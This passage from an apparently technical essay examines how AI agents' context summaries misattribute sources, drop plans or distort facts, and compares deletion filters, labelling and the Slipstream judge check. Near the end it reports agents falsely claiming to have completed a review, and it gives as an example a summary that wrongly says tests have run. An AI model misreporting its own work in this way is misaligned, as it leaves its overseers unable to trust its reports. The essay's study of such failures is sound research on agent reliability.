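| Summary entry | Does a tool output support it? | Is the class correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "I backed up `orders`." | yes | yes |
| "The user backed up `orders`." | yes, the backup exists | no, the agent made it |
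| "I still need to run the tests." | no | yes |
| "The test run is complete." | no | no |

A plan describes something that has not happened yet, so no tool output can support it. A filter that checks only for support therefore treats the last two entries alike, even though one is a faithful record and the other would make the agent skip its tests. Across the four settings, Min and Chen's program kept 28.5% to 64.9% of open to-dos but at least 92.8% of exact identifiers. Deletion was fairly safe there because each task was a single instruction that stayed visible, so the agent could usually work out the next step again. In one task, though, the program removed a note that a message should go only to newly registered people, and MiniMax-M3 then failed the task in two of three runs.

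The second row shows the opposite problem. The judge checks whether an entry's content appears in the tool outputs, and a backup file is good evidence that a backup exists, whoever made it. The entry about the killed script would probably pass too, because the answers to A1 and A2 did appear in the terminal.

Two of the rules also affect which events survive. The user's instructions do not count as a source, so in the migration log the claim about staging would have no support and the program would delete it. Min and Chen acknowledge that in longer conversations the user's earlier messages would have to count. The previous summary does count, so if the first summary includes the conclusion that `legacy_coupons` is unused, that conclusion has support in the second. This helps explain why the unsupported share fell from 29.2% of entries in first summaries to 12.6% from the third onwards. The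 share can therefore fall because an earlier summary now counts as the source for old guesses.

Labelling entries is an alternative to deleting them. OpenClaw's instructions require the summariser to keep track of which user said what and never to attribute a statement to anyone else. They contain no comparable rule for the agent's own actions and inferences, although plans have their own heading. Hermes Agent, another open-source system, places a notice before every summary that the agent should treat it as background, not as instructions. A single notice cannot show which entries are guesses. Labels on individual entries, like those in AuthMem-Bench, could, but Min and Chen tested only deletion.

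### Comparing a summary with the agent's next steps

A plan can be checked against what the agent does next. In *Slipstream*, the agent keeps working from its full history while another copy of the model writes the summary. During that time the agent takes a few more steps, which are not in the summariser's input. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent used in those steps and whether it would send the agent in the same direction. If either check fails, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

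*Slipstream* describes three kinds of failure from real runs. In a search task, the summary listed two unverified candidates but omitted the third, which was partly verified and was the answer. In a coding task, the agent had removed a function from one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone, but the summary included an instruction to remove the function everywhere. In another search task, the summary replaced the performer the agent had identified, Tom Thumb, with a different person. The paper classifies the first failure as omission, the second as commission (adding or changing information), and the third as both.

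Omission accounted for roughly 90% of the failures on its two sets of tasks, broadly in line with *CompAct-Bench*, where omissions made up 82% of all units lost or distorted. The other errors still matter. Among failed runs in *CompAct-Bench*, premature commitment was about as common as the omission of a critical fact, which occurred in 47.8% of early failures and 48.8% of runs that used up their actions.

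With two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, the check raised task success by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. In a separate comparison on coding tasks, writing the summary in parallel without the judge brought almost no improvement, so the gain there came from the check. The judge rejected only 1.0% to 8.5% of summaries, depending on the setting.

For a source test, the useful part is the agent's continued reasoning from the full history. If the agent writes "Next I will run the tests", the summary should not present them as finished, and the tester can establish this without searching for a tool output. The method has two limitations for source memory. First, the agent took an average of only 2.1 further steps during each compaction in search tasks and 3.7 in coding tasks. Second, although most errors showed up within that window, the researchers counted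 only errors that visibly changed the agent's course. If a user's claim about staging loses its source, this may have no effect until much later, when someone asks the agent what it has verified.

The comparison also uses the agent's own account as the standard. If the agent falsely claims a complete review, as agents studied by Smyth and colleagues did, and repeats the claim in its account while the other model writes the summary, a summary containing the same claim will pass.
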